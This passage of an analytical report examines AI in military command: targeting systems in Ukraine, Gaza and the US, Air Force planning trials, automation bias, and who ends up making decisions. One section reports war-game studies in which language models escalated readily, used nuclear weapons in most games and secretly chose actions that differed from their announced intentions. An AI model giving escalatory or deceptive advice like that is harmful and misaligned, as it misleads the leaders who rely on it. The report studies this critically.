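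Some of the applications were still in use in the autumn, but Samuelson did not say how many. Abandoning many of them would not necessarily be bad, because the team built them quickly to find out what worked. There are no published figures on errors or on whether cargo arrived sooner.

This may still be the most useful American example for a national command centre, which also has to read cables and brief a leader every morning. The close contact between engineers and operators may have mattered as much as the AI, because an engineer who can see the screens and ask an operator a question does not have to wait for a written request.

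In September, Reed also warned that enemies could manipulate algorithms and push planners into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026).

### How Ukraine's Delta system shares targets

Ukraine's Delta system connects many more people at the front. Development began in 2016, and soldiers can now open it on a phone or tablet. It also has its own messaging service and a marketplace where units exchange points for drones and other equipment. The Insider's *General AI* describes four main parts:

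| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Delta Monitor | Shows Ukrainian and Russian positions on a live map |
| Vezha | Collects drone video and uses AI to analyse it |
| Target Hub | Distributes targets among neighbouring units |
| Mission Control | Shows what drone crews are flying, from where, on which routes and for what task |

If a drone crew films a howitzer that its own brigade cannot reach, the AI in Vezha can help find the gun in the video, and Target Hub can pass the target to a neighbouring unit with a weapon in range. Officers can use Mission Control to see which drone crews are already working nearby. Only the video analysis clearly needs machine learning. As with Russia's Glaz/Groza, much of the benefit comes from connecting people who used to work separately.

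Delta also supplies data for training new models. In August 2026, the defence ministry gave Ukrainian companies access to Avengers Labs, a platform with about 5 million labelled video frames, mostly from Delta. The frames show tanks, artillery, infantry and drones in real combat. The companies can train models on these frames without direct access to the secret data behind them. In May, more than 100 companies were using a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, to train over 80 models that detect and intercept aerial targets.

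Ukraine's military intelligence agency uses another program, PRISMA, to plan long-range drone raids. It analyses where Russian forces detected or shot down earlier drones, finds gaps in the air defences and calculates new routes. Route planning is a good use for AI because every raid provides new data, but Russian forces can also move their defences after each raid.

It is harder to measure how much AI has helped overall. During Mykhailo Fedorov's roughly six months as defence minister, the air force raised the share of Shahed attack drones it intercepted from 83% to 91%, according to The Insider. The share that got through fell by almost half, from 17% to 9%. But Ukraine was also using many more interceptor drones, which may explain much of the improvement. These interceptors destroyed over 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, twice as many as in February, according to Ukrinform's *Deputy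 commander-in-chief of AFU* (2026).

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called Delta one of the most advanced targeting systems in the world, but his company helped build part of it, so he has an interest in praising it. In early 2025, Russian military scholars judged their own side to be one and a half to two years behind. Their assessment is more convincing because they had little reason to flatter Ukraine, though they may have wanted to persuade Russian leaders to spend more. Russia has since announced its own shared system, Svod, so the gap may have changed.

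### What Ukraine's headquarters still do by hand

AI has changed Ukrainian drone operations more than it has changed staff work. Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said in 2026 that people in command posts, from battalions to corps and above, still did the planning and data processing. They assessed enemy and friendly forces, training, weapons and supplies. Lebedenko wants AI agents to do this in minutes and simulate how a battle might go, and said projects were under way.

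In the Reuters article *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, Hunder reports that Ukraine already uses AI tools in its command systems to help plan operations and analyse Russian missile attacks. This differs slightly from the previous account, but both can be true if staff use AI for particular jobs and still put most of the plan together themselves.

In March 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry launched an AI centre called A1 with the British government. Its staff are supposed to analyse combat data, forecast enemy moves, and build autonomous systems and command tools. The ministry plans more teams for drones, artillery and long-range strikes, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine and the United Kingdom Launch Center to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

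Danylo Tsvok, who heads A1, wants a single operating system that would analyse data from the whole 1,200-kilometre front and recommend decisions at every level, from front-line units to the strategic command. Tsvok, the official responsible for the project, expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. Fedorov, the minister who launched A1, has since left office.

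Ukraine's policy is to keep a person involved in combat decisions. Tsvok thinks AI may eventually propose decisions faster than people can consider them, which would make human approval the slowest step. Russia may face the same problem. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters in April that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could greatly shorten its preparations.

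### Israel's target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli military used AI in a central targets directorate, set up in 2019, that produced targets for other units to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the directorate produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. Software explains only part of the difference, because intelligence units had many more people and sensors working on Gaza during the war than in ordinary years.

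The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham has published the most detailed accounts of these systems, in the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) describes Habsora, or "the Gospel", which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The Israeli military acknowledged using it and said that it quickly extracts intelligence and makes a recommendation to an analyst, with the aim of matching what a person would identify.

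The second system is more disputed. In *'Lavender'* (2024), Abraham reported interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They said a program called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war.

According to these officers, the military checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The officers said that staff then approved the names with little further checking, and that commanders allowed a strike on a junior militant if they expected it to kill no more than 15 or 20 civilians.

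The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024. It said it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. According to the statement, analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law. The military also said it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike and does not attack if that harm would be excessive.

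The two sides disagree partly about words, because a program that combines sources about a person could produce something its users treat as a score. They also disagree about facts, such as whether analysts really examined each name. The officers had direct experience, and several gave similar accounts, but they were anonymous and may have seen only part of the process. The military knows the whole process but has a strong interest in defending it. Records of who approved each name, when and on what evidence could settle much of the dispute, but the military has not released them.

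### Who supplied the numbers

In all of these wars, headquarters mostly used AI for the steps before a decision, such as finding objects, reading documents and preparing lists. Users usually measured its success by how many targets they produced or how much time they saved, which are easy to measure in a headquarters. Finding out whether a target was real, or whether a summary left out something important, takes much longer.

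For several of the most impressive results, the only evidence comes from people who use, run or sell the software. Samuelson, who reported the 15-second summary, was describing tools that his own team built. Cooper, who said that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds, was the commander running the campaign. Some of what is known about the LLM tools in MSS comes from unpublished Palantir documents. These people know the systems well and may be right, but none of them has published a comparison with a staff that worked without AI.

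The best independent evidence is about harm, because outsiders can examine satellite images, missile fragments and the names of the dead. They have no comparable way to see when a program prevented a mistake. The public record may therefore omit some of AI's benefits, as well as errors in places investigators could not reach.

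## Do officers who use AI advice decide better, or only faster?

Trials and simulations can compare people who use AI with people who do not. Wartime headquarters have not published such comparisons. So far, the trials and simulations show large gains in speed on narrow planning tasks, but few measure whether officers make better decisions with the software's advice.

### What counts as a better decision

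The quality of a decision is harder to measure than its speed because the outcome depends partly on luck. A decision is good if it suits the commander's aims and makes sensible use of what the staff could have known at the time. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they ask experts whether a plan would work, compare an answer with a known correct one, or simulate the plan. But experts disagree, few military questions have one correct answer, and a simulation's result depends on its programmers' assumptions.

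Because luck affects the results, researchers also need many cases. Suppose staffs with AI win 70% of simulated battles and staffs without it win 60%. Researchers would need about 350 battles with each kind of staff to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. With only a dozen battles, they could see that planning took two minutes instead of 20, but they would probably miss the difference in quality.

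The result also depends on how the officer responds to the advice. In an invented set of 100 decisions, an officer working alone gets 70 right and a program gets 80 right:

| Who is right | Decisions |
|---|---:|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the program | 20 |
| Only the officer | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

An officer who always follows the program gets 80 right. One who follows it only when it is right gets 90, and one who makes the wrong choice every time they and the program disagree gets 60, fewer than they would get alone. Testing the program by itself cannot show which of these will happen.

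### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Probasco (2024) claims in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched a far larger cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq war. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient targeting cell in US military history. The corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System (MSS) through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised finding targets, ruling out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to units. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

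Probasco wanted to explain how the Army and its contractors built the software, not to measure the quality of decisions. Her team interviewed people involved in the project between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Her comparison of the two cells omits the number of targets each handled and the mistakes each made. The staff figures may also cover different things, since the corps had about 20 people in the cell itself, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, some of whom may have worked elsewhere. Satellites and networks also improved over the 20 years between the two, so AI cannot account for the whole difference in staff.

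CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up targeting without losing any rigour or judgement because people can check the AI's labels, but it does not report how many mistakes they catch.

Army leaders hope that units using MSS will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to dismiss an obvious decoy, but not to find out whether a military building had become a school.

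### The US Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has published more detailed comparisons from a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a military team built tools for crews of battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes the three trials of 2025, each covering a different task.

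| Trial | Task | People without the tools | Software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | No time given | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people |
| DASH-3 | Plan operations that combine air, space, cyber and other forces | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% of the best tool's options were workable, against 48% of people's |

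In DASH-2 the software produced options about 400 times as fast as people, but Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said some would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). If the crews' own plans had a similar number of faults, this is consistent with the official finding that the software was about as accurate as people.

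More options also mean more checking. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 300 options would include 90 invalid ones, and a crew would need five hours to check them all at one minute each.

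DASH-3 has the most impressive result for quality. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the official scores, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, explained several reasons for caution to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

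- The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress.
- Some participants were junior, including one with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- The crews had about 20 pages of new material to read and used unclassified substitutes for their normal systems and data.
- The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them.

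A fairer test would give the crews the same tidied data, or give the software the original files.

The Air Force also compared the best tool with typical human performance, which favours the software. If seven tools each had an 80% chance of producing a workable plan, and graders marked 30 plans from each, the highest score would average close to 90% through luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 97% and 48%, but the average tool may have done much worse than the best one. The official account omits the other tools' scores and whether the graders knew which plans came from software.

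These scores are for the software's recommendations, not the crews' final choices. The Air Force said that in DASH-2 it compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, but its published figures mostly describe what the tools produced. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If officers correct the remaining 20%, the final decisions may be better than those the software or the officers would make alone, but the published results do not show how often officers made such corrections.

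According to Ohlund, none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use. Generating options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out, so the other 12 limit the total gain from doing it faster. The Air Force finished another trial in September 2026. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers teamwork and workload in that trial and how the Air Force buys software, but gives no figures for speed or quality.

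### The Chinese trial with a 43% gain

Chinese researchers have reported a smaller gain in speed from a program that helps a battalion commander. A team led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology published the work on 12 March 2026 in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. The program uses LLMs to combine battlefield reports, pick out the main dangers and identify what the commander still needs to know, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026).

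The team tested the program in a simulated beach landing against five military experts, who averaged 12 years' service and had researched amphibious warfare. With the program, the command team acted 43% faster "than before". When the simulation added electronic jamming, the program recalled important data with over 90% accuracy, which the human commanders could not match.

According to the headline, the system outperformed human commanders by 43%, but the text compares the command team's speed with its earlier speed. The percentage is also ambiguous. A job that once took 100 minutes would take 57 if the team needed 43% less time, or about 70 if it worked at 1.43 times its former speed.

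Neither result shows that the team chose better actions. Remembering a report is useful, but a commander also has to decide whether to believe it and what to do about it. Five experts are too few to represent Chinese officers, and the test took place in a simulation. CW Pakistan describes the program as deployed and part of a battalion command platform, but gives no results from real units.

### How experience changes reliance on AI

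Even a good tool can make decisions worse if people trust it at the wrong moments. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that this bias can weaken a user's real control over an AI system. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a program's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

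*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person practised identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile, then did so ten more times, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured picture. After most answers, they received a suggestion attributed to either an AI program or a human analyst. The suggestion could be right or wrong, and they could then change their answer. As a control, some answers were followed by no suggestion.

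People changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving a suggestion. For suggestions from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience:

| Background in AI | Estimated chance of changing an answer |
|---|---:|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Level at which reliance peaked | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the rise and fall in three stages. People who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it. People who know a little think they understand it but do not yet recognise its limits. People who know a lot are better at judging when to check its answers.

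The pattern fits this explanation but does not prove it. The main measure counts switches to the right answer and switches to the wrong one equally, so less switching could mean either better judgement or stubbornness. The figure for the highest level also rests on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

The participants were also members of the public. During practice, they identified an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft correctly, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had little reason to trust their own answers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute because fairly junior personnel would do this task. But a trained operator should be more confident in an identification, and a general choosing between plans has much more time and information.

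The survey described the program as thoroughly tested for half of the AI suggestions and as still in testing and training for the rest. The favourable description raised the chance of switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. A warning label on an unfinished planning tool may therefore do little to make officers more careful.

Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The survey suggests that it could get worse first, because a short course might leave a sceptical officer overconfident. In DASH-3, the crews' trust in the tools grew as they used them. That was sensible if the tools kept giving good advice, but the trial was too short to show whether officers would still check recommendations after long use.

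Some evidence does come from soldiers on operations. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification software contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including a habit of relying on the automatic settings. Over 20 years later, some staff at US Central Command reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much before the strike on the school in Minab. These cases show that serving personnel can rely too much on software, but they don't show how often this happens.

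### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used war games to study how LLMs might advise national leaders on what to do. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, although peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Jumps in violence were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The 2024 study did not compare the models with people playing the same game.

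Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison the same year, using national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and changed their choices when the scenario changed. They also failed to respond realistically to differences between opponents. The models in both studies are now far out of date, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how current models behave.

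In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Two models played rival leaders, or one model played both. On each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

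At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer and happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the highest level.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline because it held back while they escalated. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates.

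The game's rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in force was larger. A side won outright once it had gained enough territory, and two games ended with a winning nuclear strike on the last turn. A model that played to win therefore had a strong reason to escalate and almost none to make concessions, whereas a real leader who won this way could still lose several cities.

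In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a role closer to that of an adviser. The models recommended what a real country should do in 151 scenarios on nuclear policy. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios on escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The share of answers that recommended threatening to use them was much higher, from 8% to 22% depending on the model.

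A model's five answers to the same question all agreed for only 43% of the questions on escalation. For 24% of them, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something else in others. The models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often for North Korea (31% of answers) than for the United States (10%). This gap may partly reflect real differences in policy, so it is not necessarily bias.

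Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness in the answers. A headquarters could reduce that randomness to get more consistent advice, but this would not make the advice better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### What the games mean for a real staff

Models used nuclear weapons in almost every one of Payne's games but rarely recommended them in Jensen and colleagues' study. Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The models' roles and the reward for escalation probably explain much of the rest of the difference.

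The games are good evidence that a model's advice can change when there is a deadline, when a few sentences of framing change, or when the same question is asked again. An officer who asks once and gets a confident answer would not know that asking again might produce a different one. Staff should therefore ask the same question several times, change details that ought not to matter, and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning.

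The games do not show that officers would follow aggressive advice, or that the models would give the same advice to a staff with intelligence reports, lawyers and allies to consult. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios. People might also escalate more in a game, where nobody dies, than they would in office. Limiting models to fixed options can distort their advice too. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject every option, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions instead.

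### The case for using the tools anyway

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that the alternative is a tired, overloaded staff. In DASH-3, over half of the plans that people produced under pressure would not have worked. People often forgot or misremembered the new material, while the best software kept all of it. Software that makes mistakes can still improve decisions if people make more mistakes without it.

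Developers can also find and fix some faults in software quickly. In DASH-2, one change would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. When bad weather made MSS's detection algorithms less accurate, soldiers at the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed and worked with the developers to improve them. Researchers can also test a model on thousands of crisis scenarios, which they couldn't do with a general, who would remember the first one and soon get tired.

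These are good reasons to keep testing the tools, but fixing a known fault does not show how many unknown ones remain. The soldiers could see that the detections had got worse, but a planner may never learn that a recommended plan was worse than an alternative. Jensen and colleagues also note that a model may behave differently once a headquarters adds its own instructions, documents and tools. Each finished system therefore needs its own tests, and more after major changes.

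Speed can improve decisions if officers spend the time they save on checking. A crew that gets options in one minute instead of 19 could use the other 18 to check for outdated intelligence or consider how the enemy might respond. It could also use that time to approve many more strikes. Commanders decide how the time is used, so the same software could lead to better decisions in one headquarters and worse ones in another.

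### Where the evidence is good, thin or absent

| Task | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Producing options quickly for a narrow planning problem | Good, from several trials |
| Running a targeting cell with fewer people | Good enough to expect a saving, but not to measure it |
| Producing workable plans | Thin, with one large advantage for software under conditions that were hard for people |
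| Recognising and rejecting bad advice | Thin, mainly from the public identifying aircraft |
| Giving national leaders better strategic advice | Absent, because the simulations did not test leaders or staffs with and without AI |

The Air Force already has most of what it needs for a better test. It could give the software to a randomly chosen half of its crews and plant known errors in some of the recommendations. Experts could then grade each crew's final decision without knowing whether the crew had used AI.

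## Does automation move decisions towards the centre or away from it?

Automation can move decisions towards the centre or away from it, and sometimes does both at once. A shared digital map lets a leader in the capital follow a single tank, but it can also show the tank's crew what the leader sees. In Russia, China and the United States, politics and military habits seem to have had more effect than software on who makes decisions. Software still gives the centre a less visible influence, because the people who set its rankings and thresholds can steer a local commander's choice without giving an order.

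### Why leaders with a better view might take over

Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) examines how commanders from Napoleon to the Americans in Vietnam directed their forces. The telegraph, radio and helicopter each gave commanders both new options and new limitations. Van Creveld found only one constant, "an endless search for certainty".

That search can become a burden, which van Creveld called information pathology. *Direct, Plan or Influence?* (Zagurski, 2005), a student paper by a US Marine officer, describes a cycle in which a headquarters that wants more data adds staff to process it, and the new staff then ask for more data. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* similarly argues that in Iraq and Afghanistan, the demand for information at the top drew attention away from the enemy. LLMs could take over some of the report writing, but they could also make reports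 so easy to produce that headquarters ask for more of them.

Zagurski also argues that senior officers who can see tactical details will feel responsible for them. If White House officials know as much as a battalion commander and expect to be blamed for a mistake, they have a reason to make the decision themselves. Junior officers who always receive detailed instructions may never learn to act alone.

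Colonel Rick Lynch, who commanded one of the US Army's first digital brigades, could see the position of every vehicle. Zagurski quotes Lynch as saying that he could have told a single tank where to go, bypassing three layers of command. He chose not to, but expected some other commanders would. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* says that colonels now make targeting decisions that captains should make. These are the views of officers who favour delegation. Neither source counts how often superiors took over.

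Software can also centralise decisions by letting a small staff direct more units. Suppose an officer on a ten-hour shift spends an hour on each unit and can therefore direct ten. If software cuts the routine work to six minutes per unit, the officer could direct 100, as long as nothing unusual happens. Allowing for problems that the software cannot solve gives:

**units per officer = shift length ÷ (routine time + share of units with a problem × time per problem)**

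The officer can direct about 67 units if a tenth of them have a problem that takes 30 minutes, but only about 29 if half of them do, as might happen once fighting starts. A force that removed its middle headquarters because of the peacetime figure could run short of decision-makers in a war.

### Why junior commanders might gain

Van Creveld argued that an organisation without enough information for a task must either process more information or reorganise itself and the task so that it needs less. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, starts from this choice. In detailed command, information flows to the top and exact orders flow down. In mission command, superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to decide how.

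The Marine Corps prefers mission command for most operations because detailed command is slow and works badly when communications fail. According to the chapter, people who witness an event can sense how uncertain it is, but their reports usually don't convey this. An impressive display can then make a report look more reliable than it is.

AI could make mission command easier by giving a company information that used to reach only a division. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, lets one unit pass a target to a neighbour with a weapon in range. But local commanders keep this advantage when communications are jammed only if their own devices hold the data and software they need. If the planning tool runs in a distant data centre, they lose access to it when the link breaks, and their map stops updating.

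Making more decisions locally also creates more coordination work. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) expects AI to worsen coordination problems in the confusion of combat. Russian drone teams had this problem when they jammed one another.

General Charles Q. Brown tries to combine local decisions with supervision in a directive quoted in *Prediction Machines*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course page. He says leaders should delegate authority to the "lowest capable and competent level" and use command by negation, in which subordinates act unless a superior objects. A shared picture of the situation helps subordinates act, but it also gives superiors more chances to object. If objections become common, subordinates will learn to wait for approval.

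Faster planning could also blur the line between planning and execution. American military thinking takes it as given that planning is centralised and execution is decentralised, and The Strategy Bridge's *The Failed Thermostat* (2018) asks where one stops and the other starts. When a plan took days to write, local commanders had to adapt it themselves. A headquarters that can write a new one every few minutes could end up directing the execution too.

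### Which judgements can leaders make in advance?

Both arguments can be right, for different kinds of decision. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) distinguishes prediction from judgement. Prediction fills in missing information, such as the chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher. Judgement is deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecast, which can predict the chance of rain but not whether you would rather get wet or carry an umbrella.

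Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, so organisations make more of them, and someone has to decide what to do about each one. If leaders can set a rule in advance, such as "send more fuel when a brigade has less than three days' supply", software can apply it thousands of times, which encourages leaders to concentrate decisions at the top. If the right choice depends on local details, each prediction needs a new judgement, and more people throughout the organisation have to make decisions.

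Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to a standard treatment but the best treatment for diabetes or depression varies between patients. They expect the most automation in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. In combat, they expect even junior personnel to need more political judgement, as well as the technical skill to reconfigure software when something unexpected happens.

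The same system can centralise one decision and leave another to people on the spot. Lindsay points out that a ride-hailing company automates routes and billing from the centre, while drivers use their own judgement on crowded streets. A national headquarters could likewise set a rule for dividing missiles between regions and let local commanders decide when to fire them.

This is a theory based on the economics of business, and nobody has tested it by measuring who makes decisions in military headquarters. Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote it before LLMs could draft whole plans. A commentary on CSIS's nuclear policy website argues that machine prediction and human judgement will become harder to tell apart. An LLM that presents three plans has already left out others, so it has made some trade-offs before the commander sees anything.

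### Users who change the software

Headquarters do not always control the software that their forces use. *War Upon the Map* (Lindsay, 2006) traces the history of FalconView, a mapping program that grew out of efforts by F-16 users in the US Air National Guard to automate their mission planning. It spread from user to user because it made their jobs easier, according to *Department Of Defense Usage of FalconView™*. In 1997, the Air Force formally adopted the planning package that included it. The Navy released its first version in 1998 and the Army in 2002.

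Software users had good reasons to write their own programs. They knew what they needed, could do so on an ordinary computer and could copy the result almost for free. But they had other duties, changed jobs every few years and had no official authority to develop software. A local tool therefore usually needs support from higher up to last.

Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power*, a book published in 2020, offers an explanation of why control over such tools moves back and forth. Grauer, Biddle and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-9*, describe the cycle:

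1. A problem is stable, and a standard solution works well.
2. The enemy changes its behaviour, and the standard procedures no longer fit.
3. Users improvise, and their changes improve the fit.
4. The problem becomes stable again, but users keep making changes that conflict or make things worse, so the organisation returns to a standard solution.

Two of the reviewers, Stephen Biddle and Myriam Dunn Cavelty, questioned how Lindsay chose the book's four case studies. Lindsay presents the theory as a conjecture, and four cases cannot show how often military organisations follow this cycle. The theory is still a useful warning against treating conditions at one moment as a permanent trend.

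### Control through settings

A government can separately change who sees the information, who may decide, and who sets the software's defaults, thresholds and priorities. It could show every battalion the full map but keep all strike decisions in the capital. It could also let battalions decide while a central office controls what their software recommends.

In an invented example, a brigade commander has two air strikes left before dark and full authority to choose the targets. National headquarters has set the software to score each target on its value to the whole campaign, with a weight of 0.7, and its threat to the brigade, with a weight of 0.3. The commander would reverse those weights. The screen shows only the three highest-scoring targets and hides any detection below 80% confidence. The scores that would appear on the screen are in bold.

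| Target | Value to campaign | Threat to brigade | Confidence | Score with headquarters' weights | Score with commander's weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missile launcher | 9 | 2 | 90% | **6.9** | 4.1 |
| Radar | 8 | 3 | 95% | **6.5** | **4.5** |
| Bridge | 7 | 4 | 99% | **6.1** | **4.9** |
| Rocket battery | 4 | 9 | 70% | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Artillery battery | 3 | 10 | 85% | 5.1 | **7.9** |

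With headquarters' weights, the screen shows the launcher, the radar and the bridge, but not the two batteries that most threaten the brigade. The commander will probably strike two of the three targets shown. With the commander's weights, the artillery battery ranks first, but the rocket battery stays hidden until someone lowers the confidence threshold to 70%.

Even weights of 0.55 for the campaign and 0.45 for the brigade would move the artillery battery from off the screen to first place, without anyone changing the commander's authority or giving an order.

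Headquarters may have a good reason for its weights, such as when only the national staff know that the launcher is about to fire at a city. The staff could instead order the commander to strike it, and the commander could then ask why or object, which is impossible if the commander does not know the weights. Settings also matter less when local troops have their own information. A brigade under artillery fire would know about the guns and could search for them, but it might never hear about a hidden depot 100 kilometres away.

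The people who choose the settings may not be military commanders. Anthony King, a professor of war studies, argues in the 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War* that AI is reorganising headquarters but will not automate war. King interviewed 123 insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel, according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026). Civilian technicians now work alongside military staff in operational headquarters, according to a University of Exeter account of King's argument. US Transportation Command's engineers did similar work during the war with Iran. An engineer who chooses a default because it makes the screen easier to read could influence targeting without intending to.

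### How the arguments fit the three countries

In Russia, front-line units used their own tools despite a highly centralised design. Volunteers and civilian engineers wrote much of the software because the official systems worked badly, and the armed forces later adopted the programs that proved useful. CSIS reports that the Mikhailovskaya Military Artillery Academy now teaches Glaz/Groza, the software that links drones to artillery. This resembles Lindsay's cycle, in which users improvise and the organisation then standardises their solution.

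The same process can give the centre a better view of individual soldiers. The defence ministry's database of drone footage shows superiors more about each operator, but does not necessarily let them make more of the decisions. An operator could still choose targets freely, but would probably think more about how the recording will look.

Luzin expects Russian officers in a unified system to pass responsibility upwards along with their information, which could overload the central command. Some might follow a program's advice to avoid blame, while others might ignore it because they think its designers do not understand combat. Luzin also describes distrust within the military hierarchy and between political leaders and the armed forces. This fits the Marine Corps' observation that organisations marked by distrust tend towards detailed command.

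China's military doctrine prescribes mission command, but Wirth finds that Xi's concentration of power and strict Party discipline work against it. Giving a brigade commander better data would not remove the fear of punishment for acting without approval. That fear might grow if superiors could see every departure from the plan. There is no public evidence that AI has moved decisions towards or away from the centre in China.

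In the United States, every combatant command uses the Maven Smart System (MSS), but by law, orders still go through the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders. A common platform can therefore spread information without changing who has the authority to decide. It could centralise the settings, although some commands have their own versions. Public accounts of the changes to MSS after the Minab strike do not explain who can change a ranking rule, or whether a field commander can change it back.

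### What would distinguish the two views

The growing number of users cannot settle the question, because a new account may belong to someone who makes decisions or someone who only watches. Researchers would need records of decisions from before and after a headquarters adopted the software:

| What to observe | If control moves to the centre | If control moves to local commanders |
|---|---|---|
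| Who approves the same kind of strike | Higher-ranking officers | Lower-ranking officers |
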